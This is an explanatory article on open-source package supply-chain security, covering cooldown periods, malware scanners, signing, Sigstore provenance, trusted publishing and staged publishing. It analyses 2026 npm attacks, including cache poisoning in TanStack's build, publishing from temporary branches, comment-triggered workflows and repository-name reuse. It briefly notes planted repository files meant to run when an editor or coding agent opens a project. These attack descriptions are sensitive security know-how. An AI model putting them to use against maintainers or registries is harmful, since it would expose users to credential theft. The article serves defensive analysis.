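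But PyPI measures removal time from the report, while a user's waiting period starts at publication. Suppose an attacker publishes a package on Monday, someone reports it on Thursday morning, and PyPI removes it two hours later. PyPI counts this among the 66%, though a user with a one-day wait could have installed the package from Tuesday onwards. A wait works only if it is longer than the time from publication to report plus the time from report to removal, and PyPI's figures cover only the second part. They also give a report about a package that nobody installed the same weight as one about a package with a million users.

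A malicious package can go unreported for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. No practical waiting period would have protected users from it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious packages, which together had been downloaded 39,420 times in three months.

So 92% is probably too high for malicious packages in general. A one-day wait may do about that well against a hijacked version of a very popular package, because many people and scanners are watching. The Axios and s1ngularity attacks, for example, both ended within hours. The wait will do worse against obscure packages that attackers create to trick people into installing them.

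Datadog warns that attackers may also adapt by writing code that does nothing until the waiting period has passed, and that malware which doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover. Waiting doesn't help with ordinary vulnerabilities either, since an author's mistake can go unnoticed for years.

### Is it fair to wait, and is it safe?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, an essay on calpaterson.com, argues that people who wait before installing new releases rely on others to install the malware first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to do this.

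Supporters can reply that scanners find much of the malware and don't have to be victims to do so. The Axios case partly supports this. Socket's scanner flagged plain-crypto-js before Axios depended on it, and a Socket warning was the first public alarm. But Huntress began investigating more than an hour before that alarm, because it saw suspicious programs on its customers' machines. Those customers were doing what the essay describes. If more people waited, scanners would still find attacks, but there would be fewer warnings from affected machines.

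The essay also points out that people can easily bypass a waiting period by accident. A Python project may set one, but it doesn't apply when someone runs `pip install litellm` in another folder. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. A setting for the whole computer would cover every folder where the package manager offers one, but each user has to turn it on.

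The essay's alternative is an upload queue. The registry would accept a new version at once but wait a few days before letting the public download it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine it, anyone could see what had changed, and the registry could notify every maintainer of the coming release. A maintainer whose account had been stolen would then have a chance to stop it. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they move to its testing release. The server gem.coop, a community-run source of Ruby packages, offers a 48-hour delay to anyone who adds a word to the server's address.

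This is a better design than individual waiting periods because it would protect people who never change a setting, which is most people, as Bruant argued about npm's worm advice. It would also apply to one-off installs. The essay proposes the same for the skills that agents load, which have no standard lockfile. The drawback is that registries would have to decide which urgent releases could skip the queue, and pay people to review them.

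Urgency is also the main objection to individual waits. When a maintainer fixes a serious vulnerability, attackers can study the fix and use the flaw against anyone who hasn't installed it. Willison, in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, raises this problem alongside Woodruff's case. Most tools now have some way around it:

- Dependabot's security updates skip the wait, and it tells pnpm and newer versions of Yarn to ignore theirs for the same update.
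- Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if the version in the project's lockfile has a known vulnerability.
- Cargo's experimental version of the feature lets a programmer request one exact new version, which the lockfile then records, so no permanent exemption remains.

Delaying a fix by a week matters even when the vulnerability has gone undiscovered for years, because the danger rises sharply once attackers know about the flaw. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable version of a package and the public report of the flaw. The exemptions let fixes skip the waiting period, but only if someone has published a warning about the vulnerability. A fix that the maintainer releases without a warning has to wait like any other update.

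A few critics doubt the value of waiting periods altogether. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a reply to Woodruff, accepts that they are easy to set up but disputes that they really solve the problem of malicious dependencies. The evidence so far supports Woodruff on hijacked popular packages, and waiting has little downside if urgent fixes are exempt.

### How good are the scanners?

Waiting allows time for detection, so its value depends on how well detection works. Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious npm package versions and 7,288 harmless popular packages. They measured recall, the share of the malware that a tool caught, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

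| Tool | How it decides | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| GuardDog | Rules trace whether sensitive data flows to the network | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Machine learning on statistical features of the files | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| SocketAI (rebuilt from a paper) | A language model judges the code by itself | 44.4% | 98.2% |
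| Packj (static mode) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |

Harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. A build tool and a piece of malware may both start other programs, so a scanner has to work out what the code is for. Packj flagged any package that used a sensitive function, which caught nearly all the malicious packages but also 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, and they differed mainly in that IntelGuard first looked up similar attacks. Guo and colleagues caution that Socket's commercial service may do better than their version of SocketAI.

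The best detectors did well in tests, but about half of the test packages were malicious, and very few are in a real registry. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages, or 1.5%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran a different detector on 91,949 new PyPI packages over 37 days, about 2,500 a day. At IntelGuard's error rate, that would mean about 37 false alarms a day. The real number may be lower, since popular packages trigger more false alarms than average ones. The PyPI detector, which its developers tuned to be much more cautious about flagging packages, found about 2.5 malicious packages a day with two false alarms. A registry could easily check that many by hand.

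Scanning is also fast enough to fit within a one-day wait. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package in Guo and colleagues' tests, so one computer could scan a day's packages from the PyPI trial in under two hours, which leaves time for a person to look at the results.

Scanners miss some kinds of attack, however. In 21% of the malicious packages, the whole attack was in the install scripts and no JavaScript file contained malicious code, so tools that analyze code files miss them. npm 12's new default makes this gap less serious. Attacks on web pages are harder to deal with. IntelGuard caught 98.5% of packages that sent stolen data out, but only 62.5% of those that tampered with web pages, and GuardDog caught 27% of them. The chalk and debug attack also ran in web pages.

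Some tools also catch a smaller share of newer malware. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of malware from 2021 but 39% of malware from 2023, because attackers' code had become shorter and simpler, often a single command, and so looked more like ordinary software. IntelGuard stayed above 91% on malware from 2021 onwards.

About 80% of the malicious packages made no attempt to hide from scanners, which Guo and colleagues attribute to npm not requiring a scan before publication. Attackers would have more reason to hide if waiting periods became common, because their code would have to go unnoticed for days. The detection tools caught, on average, 53% of the few packages that already used tricks to disrupt analysis.

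## What do signatures and provenance prove?

Lockfiles, waiting periods and scanners limit the damage after an attacker has published a malicious version. Signatures are supposed to help earlier by letting users check that a package came from the people who normally make it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a computer generates together. The author keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a package, the author's computer calculates a signature from the private key and the package's hash. Anyone with the package, the signature and the public key can check whether they match. If they do, the signer must have had the private key, and nobody has changed the package since it was signed.

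This check doesn't show who owns the key. Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious version of the date-formatting package from the lockfile example and signs it with a new key labeled with the maintainer's name. The signature is valid, and users will notice the fraud only if they know the maintainer's real public key. They also need a way to learn whether the maintainer has retired that key or reported it stolen. For an average npm package, they would have to do this for dozens of maintainers.

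A registry can spare users this work by signing packages itself, as npm does. But users then can't detect a change made inside the registry, as *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) points out. A registry's signature also doesn't help when someone steals a maintainer's login, because the registry will sign whatever the thief uploads. Developers have long asked npm to support signing by authors. According to InfoQ (2026), npm has declined for a decade, arguing that author signing would deter contributors.

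### PGP on PyPI

For years, PyPI let authors sign their packages with PGP, a system that dates from 1991. PyCon's *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem* (2023), a conference talk about easier ways to sign, lists the work PGP required. Authors had to create keys with a confusing command-line program, store them safely and plan for their expiry. Users had to maintain their own collections of trusted keys and check signatures separately, because pip never checked them.

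PyPI stopped supporting PGP in May 2023. In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft (2023) explained the decision with an audit of the previous three years, when authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on the major public keyservers, where people look up each other's public keys. Nearly half of the others had other problems, such as having expired or not being tied to an identity. That left 36% of the keys, or about 385, that a user could have meaningfully checked. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

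One participant in a Python forum discussion, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, replied that some package authors had wanted to sign but held back because PyPI's administrators kept hinting that they would end support. Schorlemmer and colleagues provide some evidence for this, finding that signing fell after PyPI removed signatures from its website in March 2018. But discouragement doesn't explain why nearly two thirds of the keys authors did use were unverifiable.

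### Signing in other registries

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared PyPI with three registries that had different policies. For packages with at least five versions, they measured how many files had signatures and how many of those signatures were valid.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
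| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Optional until May 2023, then ended | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | No policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central's requirement got almost everyone to sign, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed. Together, these rates imply that about 71% of the files published there in 2023 had a working signature. Nearly all the failures involved the public key, which had often expired or could not be found. Some signatures with expired keys were probably valid when made, since the researchers only checked whether the key had expired by the time of the study. But in 16.8% of Maven's expired-key cases, the author signed the file after the key had expired, so the signature was never valid.

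On Docker Hub, signing was optional and rare, but every signature was valid because the tool that creates them won't upload a bad one. The four registries differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove what caused the differences, but it suggests that requiring signatures gets authors to sign and that good tools get them to sign correctly. Publicity about attacks seems to do neither. The 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malware in updates to a widely used network management program, had no clear effect on signing in any of the registries.

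### Signing without long-lived keys

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes most of the key management that proved too hard for PGP's users. A build proves its identity at the moment of signing, so nobody has to keep a private key. PyPI, npm and GitHub have adopted Sigstore.

Suppose the date-formatting package is in a GitHub repository called maria/dates. Its maintainer, Maria, releases new versions with a workflow, a file of build instructions that GitHub runs on its own machines. She has named the file release.yml. A release then goes through these steps:

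1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement, with GitHub's own signature, that records the repository, workflow file, branch and commit of the build. It expires within minutes.
2. The npm program on the build machine creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, a service that confirms who holds a key. The authority checks GitHub's signature and issues a certificate that links the key to maria/dates and release.yml. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
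3. npm writes a statement containing the package's hash and the details of the build, signs it with the private key, and discards the key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log. Nobody can change or delete an old entry without leaving traces that others can detect.
5. npm uploads the package together with the signed statement, which is its provenance attestation. The registry checks the attestation and shows it on the package's page.

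Sigstore's certificates are short-lived, so its log independently records that the build signed the package while its certificate was still valid. With PGP, the signing date comes from the signer's own computer, so users can't be sure the package was signed before the key expired. Maria can also search Sigstore's log for builds that used her project's name without her knowledge.

A user no longer needs to know Maria's key, but does need to know that maria/dates is the right repository. That is easier because the repository's name is usually in the documentation and stays the same between releases. npm does this check when a programmer runs `npm audit signatures`, but not during an ordinary install.

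Sigstore replaces PGP's web of individual trust with central authorities and depends on a handful of identity providers, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. In this example, users rely on GitHub to issue accurate tokens and on Sigstore to check them. Starting with version 3.11, Python's core developers signed releases of Python itself with both PGP and Sigstore. Python (2024) proposed dropping PGP because it requires trusted people to protect private keys for years.

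### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to control who may publish a package. On npm's website, Maria enters her GitHub account, the repository and the workflow's filename. She can also enter the name of an environment, a GitHub setting that can limit a job to certain branches. When release.yml runs, npm compares GitHub's token with what she entered. If they match, npm gives the workflow a publishing credential that expires within minutes, and creates the provenance attestation automatically.

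Trusted publishing leaves no stored npm token for a worm like Shai-Hulud to steal. GitHub's advice to maintainers after that worm began with using trusted publishing in place of tokens, as Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026) explains.

For over a year after npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025, some maintainers still had reasons to keep a token. Each package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, so a project with separate workflows for test versions and final releases might need a token for one of them. npm lifted this limit in early September 2026, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced. Maintainers also needed a token to change release tags such as `latest`, which determines the version a programmer gets when requesting a package by name alone. npm removed that need on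 September 30, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). A leftover token can be dangerous, as the Axios attack showed.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA, which stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a scale for how much confidence a user can have in a package's provenance. Its build levels run from 0 to 3:

| Level | What it requires | What it would mean for Maria's package |
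|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | She uploads the package from her laptop with no provenance |
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package | Her own script writes the record, and anyone could fake it |
| 2 | A hosted build service that produces and signs the record | GitHub's machines build the package, and Sigstore certifies the signature |
| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the project's build commands | Malicious code in one build can't affect the next one or sign a false record |

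The levels measure how hard it is to fake the record, not how safe the code is. If Maria wrote malware and built it on a Level 3 service, the package would still qualify for Level 3.

### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a set of popular JavaScript libraries for building websites. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on May 11, 2026. The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, which give access to remote computers. Endor Labs writes that TanStack "did everything right on paper". Every maintainer account had two-factor authentication, the project used trusted publishing, and all its releases had signed provenance.

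The attackers combined three weaknesses, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which draws on the project's own report. One TanStack workflow ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with more privileges than an outsider should have. The attackers used it to put their own files in a cache that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. When TanStack's real release workflow loaded that cache, the attackers' code ran on the build machine and took the identity token from its memory. npm accepted the token because it was genuine. traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of TanStack's report, adds that the attackers didn't steal any npm tokens.

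The malicious versions had valid and accurate provenance, because GitHub had run TanStack's release workflow in TanStack's repository. A user who checked the attestation before installing would have found nothing wrong.

A build service that fully met Level 3 should have stopped this attack, since Level 3 forbids letting one build poison another's cache or letting build commands reach signing secrets. But a user can't easily tell from an attestation how well the service isolated builds from each other on a particular day.

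The worm then spread beyond TanStack, and Endor Labs counted more than 160 malicious versions in all. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit the same day. Its outside investigators found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code it delivers to users. GitHub later announced that, from December 2, 2026, all public repositories would by default block the type of workflow trigger that let the attackers in.

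### Red Hat's cloud packages, June 2026

On June 1, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages that Red Hat, a large open-source software company, uses to build the web console for its cloud services. Red Hat's final count was 32 packages, according to *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). The attackers had taken over a GitHub account through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. Red Hat found no compromised versions in any of its products.

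BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), published during the attack, explains why npm accepted the packages. Red Hat's developers required a review before anyone could add code to their main branch. The attackers instead created temporary branches, some lasting only a second or so. Each contained a release workflow with the filename npm expected. Trusted publishing checked that the repository and filename matched, but it didn't check the branch or the file's contents.

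Red Hat could have closed this gap with an environment that allowed publishing only from protected branches. BoostSecurity inferred from the attack's success that the project hadn't set one up. PyPI's trusted publishing has the same gap and the same optional fix.

The provenance attestations recorded the temporary branches, but nothing checked them. A user who checked only that a package came from Red Hat's repository would have accepted it, but also requiring the main branch would have blocked it. Sigstore's log still has the entries, although npm has removed the packages.

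Adnan Khan, a security researcher quoted by BoostSecurity, commented that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let programs act as a GitHub user. Khan is right that a stolen GitHub credential can now do much of what a stolen npm token did. But publishing through GitHub leaves a public record of the repository, branch and commit, which publishing with a stolen npm token doesn't, and GitHub's branch rules can restrict who publishes this way. The attackers also used the account to plant repository files that would run when a developer opened the project in an editor or coding agent.

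### The OpenAPI code generator, August 2026

OpenAPI React Query Codegen is a tool that writes the code a website needs to communicate with a web service. In late August, attackers published ten malicious versions of it. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance.

Any GitHub user could have started this attack without stealing an account. The project had a workflow that published a test version when someone commented on a proposed change. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, the workflow didn't check whether the commenter belonged to the project, and it ran the proposed code with permission to publish. The maintainers had presumably meant to make testing convenient, and with trusted publishing, they had no secret token whose use they had to think about.

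npm no longer accepts trusted publishing tokens from workflows that a comment has started, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports. That closes this particular route. Similar cases have continued, though. In September, the security company CloudSEK linked another compromised npm package with valid provenance to a campaign called GHAPPIER, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

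### The naming flaw in trusted publishing

In October 2026, Bloom Security described a flaw in trusted publishing itself. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm identified a repository by its name, and GitHub names can pass to new owners. Suppose Maria moves her code to a company account and closes her old GitHub account. Someone else could then register the name maria, create a repository called dates with a workflow called release.yml, and publish to her npm package.

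GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same when the name changes. GitHub's identity tokens already included this number, but npm didn't check it. A malicious release would even have had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository.

GitHub prevents people from reusing the names of some popular repositories. Bloom excluded those and still found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or roughly 700 each on average, so most were small. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages, and Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used it maliciously.

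The Hacker News reports that npm recorded the repository's permanent number after the first successful release through trusted publishing, so the flaw affected only configurations that nobody had used yet. Under GitHub's fix, a new configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the permanent number. Zorz notes that GitHub hasn't said whether the fix also covers configurations that published before the change.

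Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced the fix on October 2. GitHub already knew that reused names were dangerous. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced plans to add permanent numbers to the part of the token that cloud companies use to identify a repository, because a new owner of an old name could otherwise gain access to the previous owner's cloud resources. That change applied automatically only to repositories created, renamed or transferred after June 18. npm, which GitHub owns, had the same weakness until the autumn.

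### What a user can conclude from provenance

Valid provenance shows that a particular workflow, running in a particular repository at a particular commit, produced exactly this file. It doesn't show that the project's maintainers were in control of the workflow or that the code is safe to run. BoostSecurity compares provenance to the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is encrypted. Many people took the padlock to mean that a site was honest, but phishing sites soon had padlocks too.

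Provenance is more useful when its absence serves as a warning. The malicious Axios releases had no attestation from the project's normal build. A package manager could have refused the 1.14.1 release because earlier releases on that line had provenance and this one didn't. pnpm has an optional setting that does this. To pass such a check, an attacker has to compromise the project's build or its GitHub repository, and the 2026 cases show that attackers can do this.

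Users can also check provenance more strictly than most do. Requiring the right branch as well as the right repository would have exposed the Red Hat packages, but not TanStack's, which came from the real release workflow. After an attack, the log helps investigators identify which build produced each malicious file, even if the attackers have deleted the branch and the registry has removed the package.

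### Staged publishing

In each of these attacks, the registry released the malicious versions without human approval. Staged publishing holds each new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. According to *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026), the feature was released in May 2026 and is opt-in.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing. Maria can configure trusted publishing so that release.yml can add versions to the queue but not publish them. Since September, npm has let every trusted publishing configuration queue versions by default, but maintainers have to turn on direct publishing separately. Maintainers can't approve a version until npm has finished scanning it for malware.

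BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack "cold". It would probably have stopped the 84 TanStack versions too, since they would have sat in the queue while npm emailed the maintainers about releases they hadn't made. It would also have protected packages with the naming flaw if their maintainers had allowed only staging. The OpenAPI generator is a harder case because its workflow existed to publish test versions automatically, and the maintainers would have had to give that up or approve each version by hand.

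Approval is weakest when the attacker tampers with a release that the maintainer is expecting. Maria starts a release, a compromised build adds malware to it, and a few minutes later she gets an email about a new version with the number she expects. She will probably approve it unless she checks the package's contents.

François Best, who maintains nuqs, a JavaScript library with more than three million weekly downloads, built a check for tampering. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes rebuilding each staged version from the same commit on a separate machine and comparing its hash with the one npm reports. If the hashes match, nobody has tampered with the package on GitHub's build machine. The check works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces exactly the same file. It also can't detect malware already in the source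 code.

### What it costs maintainers

Before staged publishing, Best could release nuqs by pushing code to one branch. A program then chose the version number, published the package and notified contributors in a single run. With staged publishing, a version can wait in the queue indefinitely before it is published, and Best left one there for a month. Keeping a build machine running all that time would have been wasteful, so Best split the process into three parts.

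Best now starts a workflow that uploads the staged version and drafts the release notes. After the rebuild check, Best approves the version on npm with a second factor, then publishes the release notes on GitHub, which starts another workflow that confirms the package is live and notifies contributors. Rejecting a staged version also requires a second factor, and downloading one to inspect it requires a computer that is logged in to npm. Best doesn't like leaving npm credentials on a computer, which is one reason the check compares hashes instead of downloading the file.

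The new process lets Best cancel a release before anything becomes permanent, and stage the same version number again after rejecting it. But it took a substantial rewrite, which delayed planned bug fixes and features. Maintainers of small packages, who are often unpaid, may not want to do this much work. A project like TanStack, which releases dozens of packages together, also has far more to check each time.

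Staged publishing also makes the maintainer's own computer and phone more attractive targets. A Node.js maintainer writes in Adventures in Nodeland that attackers made a professional-sounding approach and then pressed the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted the maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and other widely used packages. BoostSecurity warns that malware on a maintainer's machine might capture two-factor prompts as well as passwords. Approving from a separate device is therefore safer, and GitHub recommends that maintainers approve staged versions from a device they trust.

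## How fast did each protection spread, and why?

Most of these protections were optional at first, and only some have become defaults or requirements. Gamage and colleagues counted lockfiles in popular GitHub projects in March 2025, and PyPI published its own totals for 2025. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages from five registries, mostly in September 2026. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed all the packages in four registries in spring 2026. Tanaka and colleagues tracked Dependabot's waiting periods through April 2026.

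| Protection | First offered | Default or mandatory | Latest measured use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile, Bundler (Ruby) | 2010 | Default, 2010 | No count |
| Lockfile, npm | 2012 | Default, 2017 | 1,021 of 1,916 JavaScript projects (53%) |
| Lockfile, Yarn | 2016 | Default, 2016 | No count |
| Lockfile, Go | 2018 | Default, 2018 | 1,184 of 1,188 projects (99.7%) |
| Lockfile, Gradle (Java) | 2018 | Still optional | 3 of 323 projects (0.9%) |
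| Lockfile, Python's standard format | 2025 | Still optional | No count |
| Two-factor login, npm | 2017 | Mandatory for maintainers of top packages, 2022 | No count |
| Two-factor login, PyPI | 2019 | Mandatory for everyone, 2024 | All publishers |
| Trusted publishing, PyPI | April 2023 | Still optional | Over 50,000 projects; over 20% of the 3.9 million files uploaded in 2025 |
| Trusted publishing, RubyGems | December 2023 | Still optional | 1,799 packages, counting only those with attestations |
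| Trusted publishing, crates.io (Rust) | July 2025 | Still optional | 5,206 packages |
| Trusted publishing, npm | July 2025 | Still optional | Counted only as part of provenance |
| Trusted publishing, NuGet (.NET) | September 2025 | Still optional | No count |
| Provenance, npm | 2023 | Automatic with trusted publishing, 2025 | 57 of 111 popular packages (51.4%); 29 of 112 random ones (25.9%) |
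| Provenance, PyPI | 2024 | Automatic with trusted publishing from GitHub, 2024 | 17% of the 3.9 million files uploaded in 2025 |
| Waiting period, Dependabot | July 2025 | Default of three days, July 2026 | 135 of 1,462 projects (9.2%), before the default |
| Waiting period, pnpm | September 2025 | Default of one day, April 2026 | No count |
| Waiting period, npm | February 2026 | Still optional | No count |

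The dates for trusted publishing come from GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, and those for provenance from *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). npm first offered lockfiles through an optional command, `npm shrinkwrap`. Five years later, it began writing them automatically.

Protections might spread because they are on by default, because a registry requires them, or because an attack frightens people into using them. The table provides some support for each explanation.

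### Protections that came switched on

Go and Gradle both gained lockfiles in 2018. Go's tools write the file automatically, while Gradle writes one only if the programmer uses a special option and says which dependencies to lock. Gamage and colleagues found lockfiles in 1,184 of 1,188 Go projects but in only 3 of 323 Gradle projects. Other differences between Go and Gradle may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

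Even when a package manager creates a lockfile by default, someone still has to save it with the project. Rust's Cargo also writes one automatically, but only 772 of 1,089 Rust projects (71%) had saved theirs. The 53% figure for npm leaves out another 688 of the same 1,916 JavaScript projects that had a pnpm lockfile instead. In total, 1,709 of them (89%) had one or the other.

Provenance on PyPI also benefited from a default. Projects that used trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow began producing attestations without changing anything. When PyPI launched the feature, Sigstore reported that just over 5% of the 360 top projects, or about 19, were already publishing attestations. In 2025, slightly more than 20% of PyPI's new files came through trusted publishing, and 17% of all new files had an attestation. Most publishers who adopted trusted publishing therefore got attestations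 too. By contrast, PGP signing, which authors had to set up themselves, never became common.

But publishers still have to choose trusted publishing. More than 50,000 PyPI projects had done so by the end of 2025, almost three years after it became available. By comparison, people created more than 130,000 projects on PyPI in 2025 alone.

A new default in a program on the user's own computer takes effect only when the user upgrades. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, announced the one-day waiting period as a new default. More than five months later, Santos-Grueiro collected settings files from public projects that had turned on an optional pnpm security check. Of the 3,441 files that named an exact pnpm version, 34.4% named version 10 or earlier, which has no default wait. These developers had chosen extra protection, so the share on older versions is probably higher among ordinary pnpm projects.

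pnpm's default is also weaker than it sounds. If no version in the accepted range is at least a day old, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. In recent releases, a developer who sets the waiting period explicitly gets a strict version that refuses to do this.

Dependabot mostly runs on GitHub's servers, so GitHub could change the default without waiting for users to upgrade. In July 2026 it introduced a default three-day wait for ordinary updates (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). When projects had to set a wait themselves, only 135 of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied did so in the first ten months, from July 2025 to April 2026. The new default would have covered the other 1,327 automatically.

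### Requiring two-factor login

npm and PyPI both introduced mandatory two-factor login in stages, starting with the packages whose compromise could do the most harm. npm's first rule covered maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents, as Zahan and colleagues mention. During 2022 npm extended it to the top 500, and then to maintainers of any package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. PyPI began the same year with the most downloaded 1% of projects. It announced in 2023 that everyone would need a second factor, and enforced this from January 1, 2024.

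These rules reached people who had ignored the option for years, much as Maven Central's signing rule did. But many people met the requirement with six-digit codes from a phone app, which a fake website can steal. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) describes a July 2025 attack in which PyPI maintainers were emailed a link to pypj.org, a site that passed whatever they typed on to the real PyPI. Four maintainers logged in, and the site used their codes immediately. The attackers then published two malicious versions of num2words, a package that writes numbers out as words.

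Hardware security keys and passkeys stop this kind of attack because they respond only to the website where the user registered them. PyPI now also asks people who log in with app codes to confirm by email. It says more than 52% of its active users have a phishing-resistant second factor, but doesn't give the number of active users. npm stopped letting maintainers set up new app codes in October 2025, according to heise's *After major attack*, but let existing users keep theirs for now.

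### npm's tokens after Shai-Hulud

Two-factor login doesn't protect a package if an attacker can publish with a stolen token that skips it. Trusted publishing removes the need for such tokens. GitHub launched it for npm in July 2025 and wrote two months later that "it was our intention to let adoption of this new feature grow organically". By then the Shai-Hulud worm had used stolen tokens to spread through npm.

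GitHub announced that npm would soon allow only three ways to publish: from a person's computer with a second factor, with a token that lasted seven days, or through trusted publishing. npm then restricted tokens in steps:

- In October 2025, npm cut the default life of new publishing tokens from 30 days to seven and set a maximum of 90 days, as GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) had announced. Previously a token could last indefinitely.
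- In November, npm stopped creating "classic" tokens, its older and less restricted kind. New publishing tokens required a second factor by default, but GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) explains that maintainers could turn this off for automated builds.
- On December 9, npm revoked every remaining classic token, almost three weeks later than planned. It also began ending command-line logins after two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).
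- On July 31, 2026, tokens that skip the second factor lost the power to create other tokens, add maintainers or change a package's trusted publishing settings, as GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) reports.
- Around January 2027, these tokens will also lose the power to publish directly. GitHub says they will still be able to read private packages and to put new versions in the queue for a person to approve.

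The two-hour limit on logins addressed a weakness that CERT/CC had listed in its worm warning of March 2016, more than nine years earlier. The Axios attack came partway through these changes. By March 2026 the classic tokens were gone, but other tokens could still be used to publish without a second factor, and the attacker used a token to publish the malicious versions.

npm's eventual rules for tokens were also looser than GitHub's September plan, since a maintainer could still choose a life of 90 days. A sudden ban would have broken the release process of every project that published with a token. GitHub had said that it would make the changes gradually for this reason.

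### Why waiting periods spread so quickly

Waiting periods existed for years before package managers offered them. According to Tanaka and colleagues, the update bot Renovate introduced one in 2019, mainly to avoid broken builds. npm lets authors withdraw a new package within 72 hours, so a project that updates immediately might depend on a version that its author then withdraws.

In September 2025, the month of Shai-Hulud and the chalk and debug attack, pnpm and Yarn added a waiting period. pnpm argued that registries usually remove the malicious versions in such attacks within an hour. Bun followed in October and npm in February 2026. *Package managers need to cool down* reports that five JavaScript package managers added waiting periods within six months, with no known precedent for competing tools adopting a feature so quickly. pip added a basic version in January 2026, and Ruby's Bundler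 added one in June.

The attacks can't be the whole reason, because package managers for other languages had the same warning and moved more slowly. *Package managers need to cool down* points to the availability of release times. npm's registry had published them for each version for years, and PyPI had done so since 2022, so package managers that used these registries could add a waiting period without any change to the registry. The main index that Bundler reads has no release times, so Bundler's developers had to get them from another part of the registry. When the article appeared, developers of Go and PHP's Composer were still discussing the feature, and the article found no discussion of it for Java's Maven and Gradle.

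Individual projects responded less than the toolmakers did. Tanaka and colleagues read the commit messages and discussions for the 135 projects that had turned on Dependabot's wait. Of these, 92 gave a reason, and 83 of those mentioned security. The biggest monthly increases in adoption came in March and April 2026, around the time of the Axios attack, though the researchers can't tell how many projects were reacting to it.

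Many of the projects acted because of a warning from an automated checker. Such warnings prompted 43 of the 75 cases in which security was the only stated reason. One checker, zizmor, examines GitHub build settings and began flagging projects whose Dependabot settings had no wait or a short one. Attacks may have persuaded zizmor's maintainers to add that warning, but many projects acted only when they received it. None of the 135 projects had completely dropped the wait by the end of the study.

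### Publishing provenance is more common than checking it

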